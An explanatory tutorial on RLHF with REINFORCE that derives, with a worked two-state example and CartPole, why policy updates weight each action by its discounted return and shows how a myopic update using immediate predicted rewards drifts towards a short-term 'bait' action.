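# Why REINFORCE uses discounted returns instead of immediate predicted rewards in a toy RLHF setup

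## The toy setup: an agent, a reward model and an episode

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on tasks where people can judge performance but cannot easily write a formula for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number for each step the agent takes, and a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. In RLHF, a second program, the reward model, produces these numbers. It learns to do so from people who watch pairs of short stretches of behaviour and pick the better one in each pair. RLHF is now best known for training language models, but its modern form comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, and it also works on problems small enough to check by hand.

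The toy setup uses REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning algorithms. After an episode, REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each action the agent took in proportion to the action's discounted return. This is the predicted reward for that step plus the predicted rewards for all later steps in the episode, each reduced a little for every step of delay. A more obvious choice would be to use only the reward predicted for the action itself.

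### States, actions and returns

An agent acts in an environment over discrete time steps t = 0, 1, 2, .... At step t, the agent is in state s_t and takes action a_t, and the environment then moves it to a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For a pole on a moving cart, it must include speeds as well as positions, because positions alone don't show which way the pole is swinging. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Training changes the policy's parameters θ. An episode, also called a trajectory, is one run from a start state to termination.

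Each step also has a reward, r_t, for taking a_t in s_t, and r̂_t is a reward model's prediction of it. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto write this reward as R_(t+1) because the environment determines the reward and the next state together. They add that both conventions are widely used. Anyone who copies the textbook's formula into code that stores the reward for a_t as r_t, without changing the subscript, will leave out that action's reward.

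The return from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ...

Some authors call the return the reward-to-go. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 counts as 2.7 if it comes one step later, 2.43 after two steps and about 1.05 after ten. The return is a plain sum of the rewards when γ = 1 and just r_t when γ = 0. Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic".

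G_t includes only rewards from step t onward. It can be written recursively as G_t = r_t + γ G_(t+1), with a return of zero once the episode is over. This makes returns quick to compute by working backwards from the last step, multiplying the following step's return by γ and adding the current reward. Each return is calculated from a single episode, so the same action in the same state can have a high return in one episode and a low one in another, because the policy picks the later actions at random.

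In this framework, the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with chess, where the natural reward is +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every move before the last. If the designer also rewarded capturing pieces, the agent might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without giving them a reward function, even when one existed. They assumed instead that a person could compare two segments, which are short stretches of an episode with a fixed number of steps. The person saw each segment as a clip of one to two seconds and could prefer one clip, call a tie, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

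To get from choices to numbers they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, derives it in a few lines. Suppose that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with a probability equal to the strength of item 1 divided by the two strengths together. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score R, which may be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential leaves only the difference between the scores:

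P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ, or sigmoid, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the items are segments, a segment's score is the sum of the model's predicted rewards for its steps. If these sums are 3 for the first segment and 1 for the second, the difference is 2, and the model predicts that the labeller chooses the first segment with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Equal sums give 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the prevalent approach, and *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to correct a learned model of an environment's dynamics, starts from the same formula.

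Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these probabilities agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. For one pair it is

loss = −μ₁ log P(1 preferred to 2) − μ₂ log P(2 preferred to 1)

where μ₁ and μ₂ record the label: 1 and 0 if the person chose the first segment, 0 and 1 if the second, and one half each for a tie. In the worked case, a labeller who chooses the segment with the sum of 3 produces a loss of −log 0.88, or about 0.13. One who chooses the other segment produces a loss of about 2.13, and training then moves the predictions a good deal further. The slope of the loss with respect to any single predicted reward in the first segment is P − μ₁, which is −0.12 after the expected choice and +0.88 after the surprising one.

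That slope is the same for every step in the clip. If a person preferred a clip because of something in its last half second, the label still pushes up the predicted reward for every step equally. The reward model can learn different rewards for different steps only because similar steps appear in many clips, alongside different steps each time. Nobody scores individual steps, so the per-step reward that a toy agent receives is inferred from labels on whole clips.

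The segments need equal lengths because only the difference between their summed rewards matters. With equal lengths, a constant added to every predicted reward adds the same amount to both sums and cancels, so the labels cannot determine it, though it does not cancel inside a return. The two kinds of sum also differ slightly in discounting. Christiano and colleagues sum the rewards in a segment without discounting, which assumes that a person does not care when in the segment a good thing happens, but their agents trained with discount factors of 0.995 on the robots and 0.99 on the Atari games. They note that discounting within the segment would also have been reasonable, and *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) allows for it. Over a 25-step segment with a discount factor of 0.99, the last reward would still have kept almost four fifths of its weight, so the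 mismatch is mild there.

Labellers also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random. This lowers the example's 0.88 to about 0.84 and, more usefully, stops the probability from ever reaching 1. They also told contractors to judge only events visible in the clip. If a labeller instead prefers a clip because the agent makes sound decisions in it, the label doesn't reflect a sum of rewards, and a model fitted to such labels learns a different quantity.

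### The loop

The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that ordinary preference learning uses the learned function to compare things, whereas RLHF uses it to train an agent. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy acts in the environment and produces episodes. The reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards. Meanwhile, the system picks pairs of segments from the same episodes and sends them to a person, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. The policy then trains on the new predictions and produces new episodes, and the process repeats.

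When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agents optimized that part. On Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. When the researchers compared single frames instead of segments on the robotics tasks, they found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

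With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight simulated robotics tasks. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and gave mixed results. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but on Enduro, a driving game, it beat the same learning algorithm trained on the real score. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so small gaps between the curves are weak evidence. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 1,400 comparisons from a simulated labeller, which always preferred the clip with more true reward, did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. The researchers guessed that the reward model had learned to give positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

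The same loop is still in use, though the labeller need not be a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) alternates between updating the reward function and the policy to train a simulated robot arm, using preferences from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text.

CartPole, a classic test problem in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, is a small example of the loop. At each step, the agent receives four numbers and pushes the cart left or right. Gymnasium is a public library of such environments, and its guide *Basic Usage* lists the four numbers as the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the built-in reward is +1 for every step, including the last, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart reaches the edge of the track, or after 500 steps.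 A push that steadies the pole therefore earns the same immediate reward as one that leads to its fall.

A small public implementation of RLHF replaces that built-in reward with one learned from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran acting, labelling and reward learning in parallel, with contractors supplying a steady flow of labels. One person at home cannot label that steadily, and if labels stop while training continues, the reward model or the agent may overfit to old data. The implementation therefore collects a batch of clips and waits until the user has labelled all of them. It then trains the reward model for a fixed number of passes and the agent for a fixed number of iterations, and samples the next batch from the updated agent.

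In the reported experiment, after one round of labels the agent kept the pole up but let the cart drift to the left. The goal was to keep the cart in the centre, which the built-in reward does not require, and after a second round only a tiny drift remained. Labelling and training together took less than 30 minutes. On two Atari games, the agents learned some sensible behaviour and then stopped improving. The evidence is a set of videos without scores, but it shows that the whole loop can run on one person's machine.

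### A two-step example

CartPole is already too big to work through by hand. The following problem has two states and four possible steps.

The agent starts in state S, where it can choose "bait" or "walk". Bait gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Walk gives a reward of 0 and leads to state M. In M the agent can choose "forward", which gives a reward of 3, or "back", which gives 0. Either choice ends the episode. The policy has one parameter for each state. The probability of walk in S is p = σ(θ_S), and the probability of forward in M is q = σ(θ_M), where σ is the same sigmoid as before. An untrained policy has both parameters at 0, so p = q = 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9.

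Only three episodes are possible. In the second, "forward" is the last action, so its return is its own reward, G_1 = 3. "Walk" comes one step earlier, and its return is G_0 = 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

| Episode | Probability at p = q = 0.5 | Rewards | Return from S (G_0) | Return from M (G_1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bait | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | M not reached |
| walk, forward | 0.25 | 0, then 3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| walk, back | 0.25 | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 |

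Suppose the reward model has learned these rewards exactly, so that r̂_t = r_t at every step. Its predictions then match the choices of a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model, for clips of any length. When comparing single steps, the labeller prefers bait to walk with probability σ(1 − 0), about 0.73. When comparing whole episodes, the labeller prefers walk and forward to bait with probability σ(3 − 1), about 0.88 as calculated earlier, where a blank step of reward 0 follows bait to make the lengths equal. The two preferences are consistent because the walk step itself has a reward of 0.

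The loop of Christiano and colleagues trains a policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards over an episode, but it does not specify an algorithm. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* adds a discount to that objective, which still covers whole episodes. REINFORCE updates the policy one action at a time, and it needs a single number to multiply the update for each action. That number could be the action's predicted reward or its return. The two are equal for bait, forward and back, because each of these actions ends the episode. After an episode of walk and forward, however, walk has a predicted reward of 0 and a return of 2.7, so the choice changes the update for walk.

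## How REINFORCE turns returns into a gradient

Choosing between an action's predicted reward and its return requires defining what training should maximize and then differentiating it. The derivation uses little more than one calculus identity and the fact that probabilities sum to 1.

### From the objective to a gradient

Training should maximize the average discounted return from the start of an episode, J(θ). Write τ for a trajectory, P(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces it, and R(τ) for the discounted sum of all its rewards, which is the same as G_0. Then

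J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ) R(τ)

In the two-step example, this sum has one term for each of the three possible episodes:

J = (1 − p) × 1 + pq × 2.7 + p(1 − q) × 0 = 1 − p + 2.7pq

The untrained policy scores 1.175. A policy that always walks and then always goes forward scores 2.7, the highest possible value.

The gradient ∇J is the list of slopes of J with respect to each parameter, and gradient ascent repeatedly moves θ a small distance along it. This example is small enough to differentiate directly. The slope of a sigmoid p with respect to its own parameter is p(1 − p), so

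∂J/∂θ_S = p(1 − p)(2.7q − 1) = 0.25 × 0.35 = +0.0875

∂J/∂θ_M = 2.7p × q(1 − q) = 1.35 × 0.25 = +0.3375

Both slopes are positive, so training should make walk and forward more likely. The slope for θ_S would be negative if q were below about 0.37, because an agent that rarely goes forward in M is better off taking the bait.

Nobody can do this for CartPole, because a 500-step episode with two actions per step allows 2^500 action sequences, and the agent has no formula for the cart's motion. It can only run episodes and average the results. Running the policy produces each trajectory τ with probability P(τ), so an average over episodes estimates a sum of the form Σ P(τ) f(τ). The gradient of J is Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ), which doesn't have this form because the slopes ∇P(τ) aren't probabilities. Some are negative, and they add up to zero over all trajectories.

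An identity fixes this. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so by the chain rule ∇ log P = ∇P / P, and therefore

∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇ log P(τ)

Substituting this into the gradient gives

∇J = Σ_τ P(τ) R(τ) ∇ log P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇ log P(τ)]

where E is the average over episodes that the current policy produces. This is something an agent can estimate by sampling, provided that it can compute ∇ log P(τ).

The probability of a trajectory is a product. It starts with the probability of the start state. Each step then contributes the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state:

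P(τ) = P(s_0) × Π_t π(a_t|s_t) P(s_(t+1)|s_t, a_t)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ) = log P(s_0) + Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_(t+1)|s_t, a_t)

Only the terms with π contain θ. Changing the policy's parameters doesn't change the physics of the cart, so every other term has a gradient of zero, and what remains is

∇ log P(τ) = Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)

This is why REINFORCE needs no model of the environment. The transition probabilities still determine which episodes occur, but the agent doesn't need to know them. The reward model contributes no derivative either. Its parameters are separate from the policy's and stay fixed while the policy updates, so REINFORCE needs only its numerical outputs. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* go through the same steps for undiscounted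 rewards.

Each ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) is a score function, the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. In state S, the score for θ_S is 1 − p after walk and −p after bait, or +0.5 and −0.5 for the untrained policy. Putting the pieces together,

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)]

In this form, every action in an episode has the same weight, the total for the whole episode.

### Earlier rewards drop out, later ones stay

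When REINFORCE uses the reward total for the whole episode, it credits an action with rewards that the agent collected before taking it. These earlier rewards contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because the score function has a mean of zero under the policy in any state.

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total amount. In state S, the mean gradient of the log-probability is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0.

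Now take a reward r_k from some step k before step t. Its contribution to the gradient through action a_t is

E[γ^k r_k ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)]

If we hold fixed everything that happened before the agent chose a_t, r_k is a known number and can move outside the average. This leaves the mean score in state s_t, which is zero. The same holds for every history, so the contribution is zero overall.

The argument fails for rewards that come after the action, because holding such a reward fixed changes the probabilities of the action. The untrained policy walks in half of its episodes, but it walked in every episode that contains a reward of 3, so the average score for θ_S in those episodes is +0.5 instead of zero. The later reward contributes 0.25 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = +0.3375 to the slope for θ_S. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, which supplies the full proof for the course, illustrates the difference with a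 person who each morning either jogs or goes to work early, with even odds. If you know they went to work early, you know they didn't jog, but knowing what happened before the decision doesn't change the odds.

Suppose the reward for walk were 5 instead of 0. The whole-episode weight would then be 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 on forward and 5 on back. An episode of walk and back would make back more likely, even though back received no reward. On average the 5 has no effect, because it multiplies a score of +0.5 as often as a score of −0.5. In a small batch of episodes the two rarely balance exactly, so including earlier rewards adds noise to the estimate.

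The proof requires that the reward for a step not depend on later actions. A reward model that scores each step using only that step's state and action meets this condition. If the model also used later frames to score a step, an action could affect the rewards of earlier steps, and dropping those rewards could bias the gradient.

Removing the earlier rewards from R(τ) leaves γ^t r_t + γ^(t+1) r_(t+1) + ... for step t, which is γ^t G_t. The gradient becomes

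∇J = E[Σ_t γ^t G_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)]

So the weight on "walk" is its return, 2.7. The derivation doesn't give the action's own reward a special role. A reward can be dropped from the sum only if its product with the score averages to zero, which is generally not true of rewards that come after the action.

The formula discounts twice. G_t discounts each reward by its delay after step t, and the outer factor γ^t discounts G_t by the delay from the start of the episode to step t. Lambert and *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, omit the outer factor. The later discussion of the discount factor covers this omission.

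The table works out the weighted scores for each episode of the two-step example, with its original rewards and the outer factor included.

| Episode | Probability | Contribution to θ_S | Contribution to θ_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| bait | 0.5 | 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | M not reached |
| walk, forward | 0.25 | 2.7 × 0.5 = +1.35 | 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = +1.35 |
| walk, back | 0.25 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0.9 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0 |
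| Average | | +0.0875 | +0.3375 |

The averages match the slopes from direct differentiation, but no single episode gives an estimate close to +0.0875, and half the episodes push θ_S in the wrong direction. The episode that ends with *back* changes nothing. Unless one subtracts a baseline from the return, *back* becomes less likely only because other episodes make *forward* more likely.

### The policy gradient theorem

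Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, reached the same gradient by summing over states instead of trajectories. Their policy gradient theorem is

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The weight d(s) is Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s), the sum of the probabilities of being in state s at each step t, each discounted by γ^t. This γ^t is the outer factor in their version.

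In the two-step example, d(S) = 1 and d(M) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The action values are 1 for bait, 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35 for walk, 3 for forward, and 0 for back. Slightly increasing θ_S raises the probability of walk at a rate of 0.25 and lowers that of bait at the same rate, and θ_M does the same for forward and back. The slope for θ_S is 1 × 0.25 × (1.35 − 1) = 0.0875, and the slope for θ_M is 0.45 × 0.25 × (3 − 0) = 0.3375, as before.

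The proof starts from the value of a state, V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a). By the product rule,

∇V(s) = Σ_a [∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)]

An action value is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate reward doesn't depend on θ, so ∇Q(s,a) is γ times the average of ∇V over the next states. ∇V(s) is therefore Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) plus the discounted average of ∇V over the states that follow. Repeatedly substituting this expression for each following state's gradient gives one such sum for every state along the way, weighted by the probability of reaching that state and by one factor of γ per step. In the example, one substitution is enough, and ∇V(S) is the term for S plus 0.45 × ∇V(M).

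The theorem's formula has no derivative of d(s), even though raising θ_S changes d(s) by making the agent reach M more often. Sutton and colleagues call this the theorem's key aspect because it makes the gradient convenient to estimate by sampling. The agent doesn't have to work out how its parameters affect the states it visits.

That effect is inside Q. To find it, write J as a sum of immediate rewards, where r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s:

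J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a)

Differentiating this with the product rule gives

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) r(s,a) + Σ_s ∇d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a)

An agent that weights each score by the immediate reward estimates only the sum with ∇π. Its update leaves out the sum with ∇d, which describes how the policy changes the states that the agent reaches. For θ_S, the sum with ∇d is +0.3375, almost four times the whole gradient. (This value equals the slope for θ_M only because p and q are both 0.5.) The policy gradient theorem replaces r with Q, and the sum with ∇d is no longer needed because the action value of walk already includes the rewards that the agent later receives in M.

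The agent doesn't know Q, but it observes returns. Q(s_t, a_t) is by definition the mean of G_t given the state and the action, so G_t is an unbiased sample of it. After walk, the return is 2.7 half the time and 0 the other half, so its mean is 1.35. OpenAI's *Extra Material* includes a proof that the gradient is the same with G_t as with Q. With the trajectory fixed up to and including a_t, the score is constant, and averaging G_t over everything that can follow gives Q.

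The theorem sums over all actions in a state, but an episode contains only the action the agent took. Likely actions are sampled more often, so the sampled version divides by π(a|s) to correct for this, which gives the score function ∇π/π again. With p = 0.9, the score for θ_S is +0.1 after a walk and −0.9 after a bait. For the same return, a bait moves the parameter nine times as far as a walk, but it occurs one ninth as often.

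When the rewards come from a reward model, Q is the action value under the predicted rewards. The gradient estimate is then unbiased for the objective defined by those predictions, which may differ from what the labellers wanted.

### The algorithm

REINFORCE follows directly from the formula. In the toy RLHF setup, α is the step size and an episode has T steps:

```
repeat
    run one episode with the current policy, storing each s_t and a_t
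    for each t:  r̂_t ← reward model's output for (s_t, a_t)
    G ← 0
    for t = T − 1 down to 0:
        G ← r̂_t + γ G
        w_t ← γ^t G
    θ ← θ + α Σ_t w_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)
```

The inner loop computes the returns backwards from the last step. With α = 0.1, an episode of walk and forward raises both parameters by 0.135 and both probabilities from 0.5 to about 0.534. An episode of bait lowers θ_S by 0.05. The agent can update only after the episode ends, because the first action's return includes the last reward.

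OpenAI's course includes a short Python program for the version that weights every action by the episode's total. Changing it to use returns takes one new function with the same backward loop and changes to two other lines. The function doesn't discount, and adding a factor of γ can give wrong returns if the rewards are stored as integers, because the function stores the returns in a NumPy array of the same type. In the two-step example, the 2.7 for walk would become 2.

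REINFORCE implementations usually minimize the loss −Σ_t w_t log π(a_t|s_t) and use a library to compute its gradient. The library must treat the weights w_t as constants. If the reward model is a neural network in the same program and the programmer forgets to detach its outputs, the library will also compute gradients for the reward model's parameters. An optimizer that updates both networks could then reduce the loss by lowering the predicted rewards, without improving the policy's behaviour.

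Even with constant weights, this loss does not measure performance, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way. Its slope matches the policy gradient only at the parameters that produced the episodes. Suppose the agent takes the bait in one episode and then keeps minimizing the loss on that episode. The loss is −log(1 − p), which starts at 0.69 and falls towards 0 as p falls towards 0, but if q stays at 0.5, the agent's expected return also drops, from 1.175 to 1. REINFORCE avoids this by taking one gradient step and then running new episodes with the updated policy.

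### Williams's two versions

The name and the method come from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. REINFORCE is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which describes the update

Δw = α (r − b) e

The nonnegative factor α is the step size, the offset reinforcement r − b is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility e is the score function. Williams derives the eligibility for a unit that outputs 1 with probability p, where p is the sigmoid of the input x times a weight. If the unit's output is y, its eligibility is (y − p)x. With x = 1 and walk as output 1, this is the score for θ_S.

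The r in this update is an immediate reward. Williams limits the paper to immediate reinforcement, "with one limited exception", and defines the term to mean that the reward depends only on the most recent input and output. He also assumes that the environment picks each input independently of what came before, so an action can't affect which situation comes next. Under these assumptions, later rewards are as unrelated to the current action as earlier ones, so they also average to zero when multiplied by that action's score, and only the immediate reward remains from the return. Williams proves that the average update equals α times the gradient of the expected reward. A 1996 survey of reinforcement learning likewise places its section *REINFORCE Algorithms* under the heading "Immediate Reward".

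This history may explain why weighting by r̂_t looks natural, since it is the original formula with a predicted reward in place of r. But the formula's assumption doesn't hold in CartPole, because every push changes the position and speed the agent faces next.

The exception is a task in which the network acts for k steps and receives a single reward r at the end. To handle it, Williams imagines one copy of the network for each step, with the same weights in every copy. The copies together form one larger network with an immediate reward, so his earlier proof applies to it. A weight's slope is the sum of the slopes of its copies, and the update becomes

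Δw = α (r − b) Σ_t e(t)

Every action in the episode gets the same weight, no matter how long before the reward it came. With no discounting and no earlier rewards, the return from every step equals the final reward r, so this weighting agrees with the general formula.

Williams gives rewards at every step only a paragraph. One could replace r with the sum of all the rewards, he writes, but if each reward depends only on earlier inputs and outputs, there is a potentially better way. Roughly, one treats the task as k overlapping episodes that all begin at the start. He omits the details, but they are easy to fill in. The episode that ends with reward r_k contains only the actions up to step k, so its update is r_k times the sum of their scores. Adding up the updates for all k episodes gives

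Σ_k r_k Σ_(t≤k) e(t) = Σ_t e(t) Σ_(k≥t) r_k

On the left, each reward multiplies the scores of the actions up to and including its own step. On the right, each action's score multiplies the sum of rewards from its own step onward, which is the undiscounted return. Replacing r_k with γ^k r_k changes this return to γ^t G_t, the weight derived above.

Williams found REINFORCE generally very slow in simulations, and the episodic version especially so, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2000 that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods that use value functions and had received relatively little attention. REINFORCE can also settle permanently on a worse action even when the expected update always favours the better one. Williams notes that this can happen in a simple special case with two actions.

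## What goes wrong when the immediate predicted reward is used

If the loss is just −r̂_t, the negative of the reward model's output, with no score function, training doesn't change the policy at all. Multiplying the score function by r̂_t instead of the return does change the policy, but sometimes in the wrong direction.

### Minimizing the negative predicted reward

Training the policy by differentiating r̂_t requires the derivative of r̂_t with respect to the action and the derivative of the action with respect to θ. The reward model is usually a neural network, so a library can compute the first derivative if the action is one of the network's inputs, but it gets no gradient for the second.

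A program can sample an action in state S of the two-step example by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1, then choosing walk if u is below p and bait otherwise. If u = 0.3, the action is walk at p = 0.5 and still walk at p = 0.51. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the action only when u falls between those two numbers, which happens in 1% of episodes. The action changes from bait to walk in those episodes, so the average reward depends on p. But for a fixed u, the sampled action is a step function of p, so the derivative of a single sampled reward is zero everywhere except at the jump.

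The *Probability distributions* documentation page for PyTorch, a machine learning library, states that a program can't backpropagate (compute gradients) directly through random samples. A user on the PyTorch forum asked what happens when a sampled action is used in later calculations. According to the answer in *Does distributions.Categorical use REINFORCE for the gradient calculation?*, no gradient passes through the action by default, because PyTorch marks it as not requiring one. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) likewise treats the gradient of any sampling operation as zero.

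The environment also breaks the gradient path. A push in CartPole affects later predicted rewards by moving the cart and pole, but an ordinary simulator returns the next state as plain numbers, so an automatic differentiation library has no record of the computation to differentiate.

If the reward model's parameters are frozen, PyTorch stops with an error because the loss contains nothing to differentiate. If they are trainable, the program runs and the gradients go to the reward model, as they do when a programmer forgets to detach REINFORCE's weights. But here, an optimizer that includes those parameters raises the predicted reward without changing the agent's behavior.

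In some problems, −reward is a valid loss, and PyTorch gives code for one. The action has to be a real number, such as the force of a push. The policy outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the program computes the action as μ + σε, where ε is random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the policy's parameters θ. The action is then a smooth function of θ. According to *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (2017), this method, called the pathwise derivative, requires a sample that has such a form and an objective that is differentiable.

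A differentiable action is enough to train the policy on the reward for the same step. To include the action's effect on later rewards, the program also needs a differentiable model of the environment's dynamics, and its loss must still sum the rewards from later steps. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) notes that pathwise estimates usually have less variance than score-function estimates, but their gradients can explode over long time series. The score function works even when the dynamics or the reward function are discontinuous. CartPole's choice between left and right is discrete, so a pathwise method would first have to replace it with a continuous approximation.

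For a small set of actions there is an easier repair. The program can ask the reward model to score every action available in the current state and then average the scores using the policy's probabilities:

Σ_a π(a|s) r̂(s,a)

The probabilities are differentiable, so a gradient reaches the policy. In state S the average predicted reward is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p, and its slope with respect to θ_S is −0.25. Because the slope is negative, the repaired loss lowers p and trains the agent to choose the bait, the action with an immediate predicted reward of 1.

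### The expected myopic update

The myopic update keeps REINFORCE's score function and changes the weight:

Σ_t r̂_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)

PyTorch's REINFORCE example samples one action, takes one step in the environment, and multiplies the action's negative log-probability by the reward for that step. This is correct for a one-step episode, but copying those lines into a loop over a longer episode produces the myopic update.

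The myopic update has no outer factor γ^t and applies to every action in the episode. It therefore differs slightly from setting γ = 0 in the previous section's algorithm, which would make that factor zero for every action after the first.

Its expected value is the sum with ∇π that the product rule gave in the previous section,

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) r(s,a)

where d(s) is now the expected number of visits to s in an episode, without the discounting that the policy gradient theorem applies to it. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove a lemma about policy gradient updates that omit the outer factor, and at γ = 0 it reduces to this expression.

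An update that uses returns has Q(s,a) in place of r(s,a), so with the same visit counts it also includes

γ Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')

The innermost sum is the reward the agent can expect after action a takes it to its next state. The whole term measures how that expectation changes when the policy shifts probability from one action to another. Leaving it out biases the gradient estimate, and running more episodes reduces the variance without removing the bias.

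Schulman and colleagues prove a general rule for calculations that mix sampled variables with ordinary functions. When the parameters affect the costs only through sampled variables, the gradient multiplies each variable's score by the sum of all costs downstream of it. In an episode, every reward from step t onward is downstream of a_t, but the myopic update uses only the reward at step t.

### The two-step example ends at the bait

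In state S, the immediate predicted reward is 1 for bait and 0 for walk. The myopic update for θ_S is therefore p(1 − p)(0 − 1), or −0.25 for the untrained policy, whereas the correct gradient is +0.0875. The myopic update omits the effect of reaching M more often, which contributes +0.3375.

The myopic update for θ_S is negative at every value of p and does not depend on q or the reward for forward. If the reward for forward were 3,000 instead of 3, the update would still be −0.25.

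The myopic update for θ_M has the right sign because forward and back both end the episode, so no later rewards are left out. Its value is 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 = +0.375, which differs from the correct value of +0.3375 only by the outer factor of 0.9. The agent therefore learns what to do in M while learning not to go there. The table uses exact expected updates with a step size of 0.1, so it contains no sampling noise.

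| Updates | p, myopic | q, myopic | Expected return, myopic | Expected return, trained with returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 2.68 |

The myopic agent's return rises at first because the gain from learning to go forward outweighs the loss from walking less often. The return is still rising after 30 updates, so someone who stopped there might conclude that the method works but is slow. After 100 updates, the agent walks in only 13% of episodes, even though walk has an action value of about 2.3, more than twice that of bait. Its return eventually approaches 1, the reward for the bait. The outcome can be worse in other tasks, and Nota and Thomas construct one in which exact updates at γ = 0 lead to the worst possible policy.

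An agent trained with returns can still be short-sighted, because an action value counts the later rewards that the current policy would earn, which may be far below what a better policy could earn. While q is below about 0.37, this agent also moves towards the bait. Once q passes that value, it moves away from the bait, while the myopic agent keeps moving towards it.

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) traces this remaining short-sightedness to the way a policy samples each action independently. Suppose a policy always goes left, and a tiny change dθ makes it go right with probability dθ at each step. The probability of an episode with two right moves is then on the order of dθ², which is too small to affect the gradient. If the reward requires both moves, it therefore contributes nothing to the gradient at that point. So using the return corrects the bias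 of the myopic update, but gradient ascent on returns can still get stuck.

### CartPole with a constant reward

If a reward model learns CartPole's built-in reward perfectly, it outputs 1 whatever the agent does, and the myopic update becomes the sum of the scores. Each score has a mean of zero, so the expected update is zero for every policy.

Individual episodes still change the parameters. A positive weight makes each sampled action more likely, so an episode that happens to contain more left pushes than expected under the policy will make left pushes more likely. The next episode may do the opposite, so the policy keeps changing without improving.

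The return does distinguish good pushes from bad ones, because it depends on how long the episode continues. With n steps remaining, including the current one, the return at a reward of 1 per step is

G_t = 1 + γ + ... + γ^(n−1) = (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

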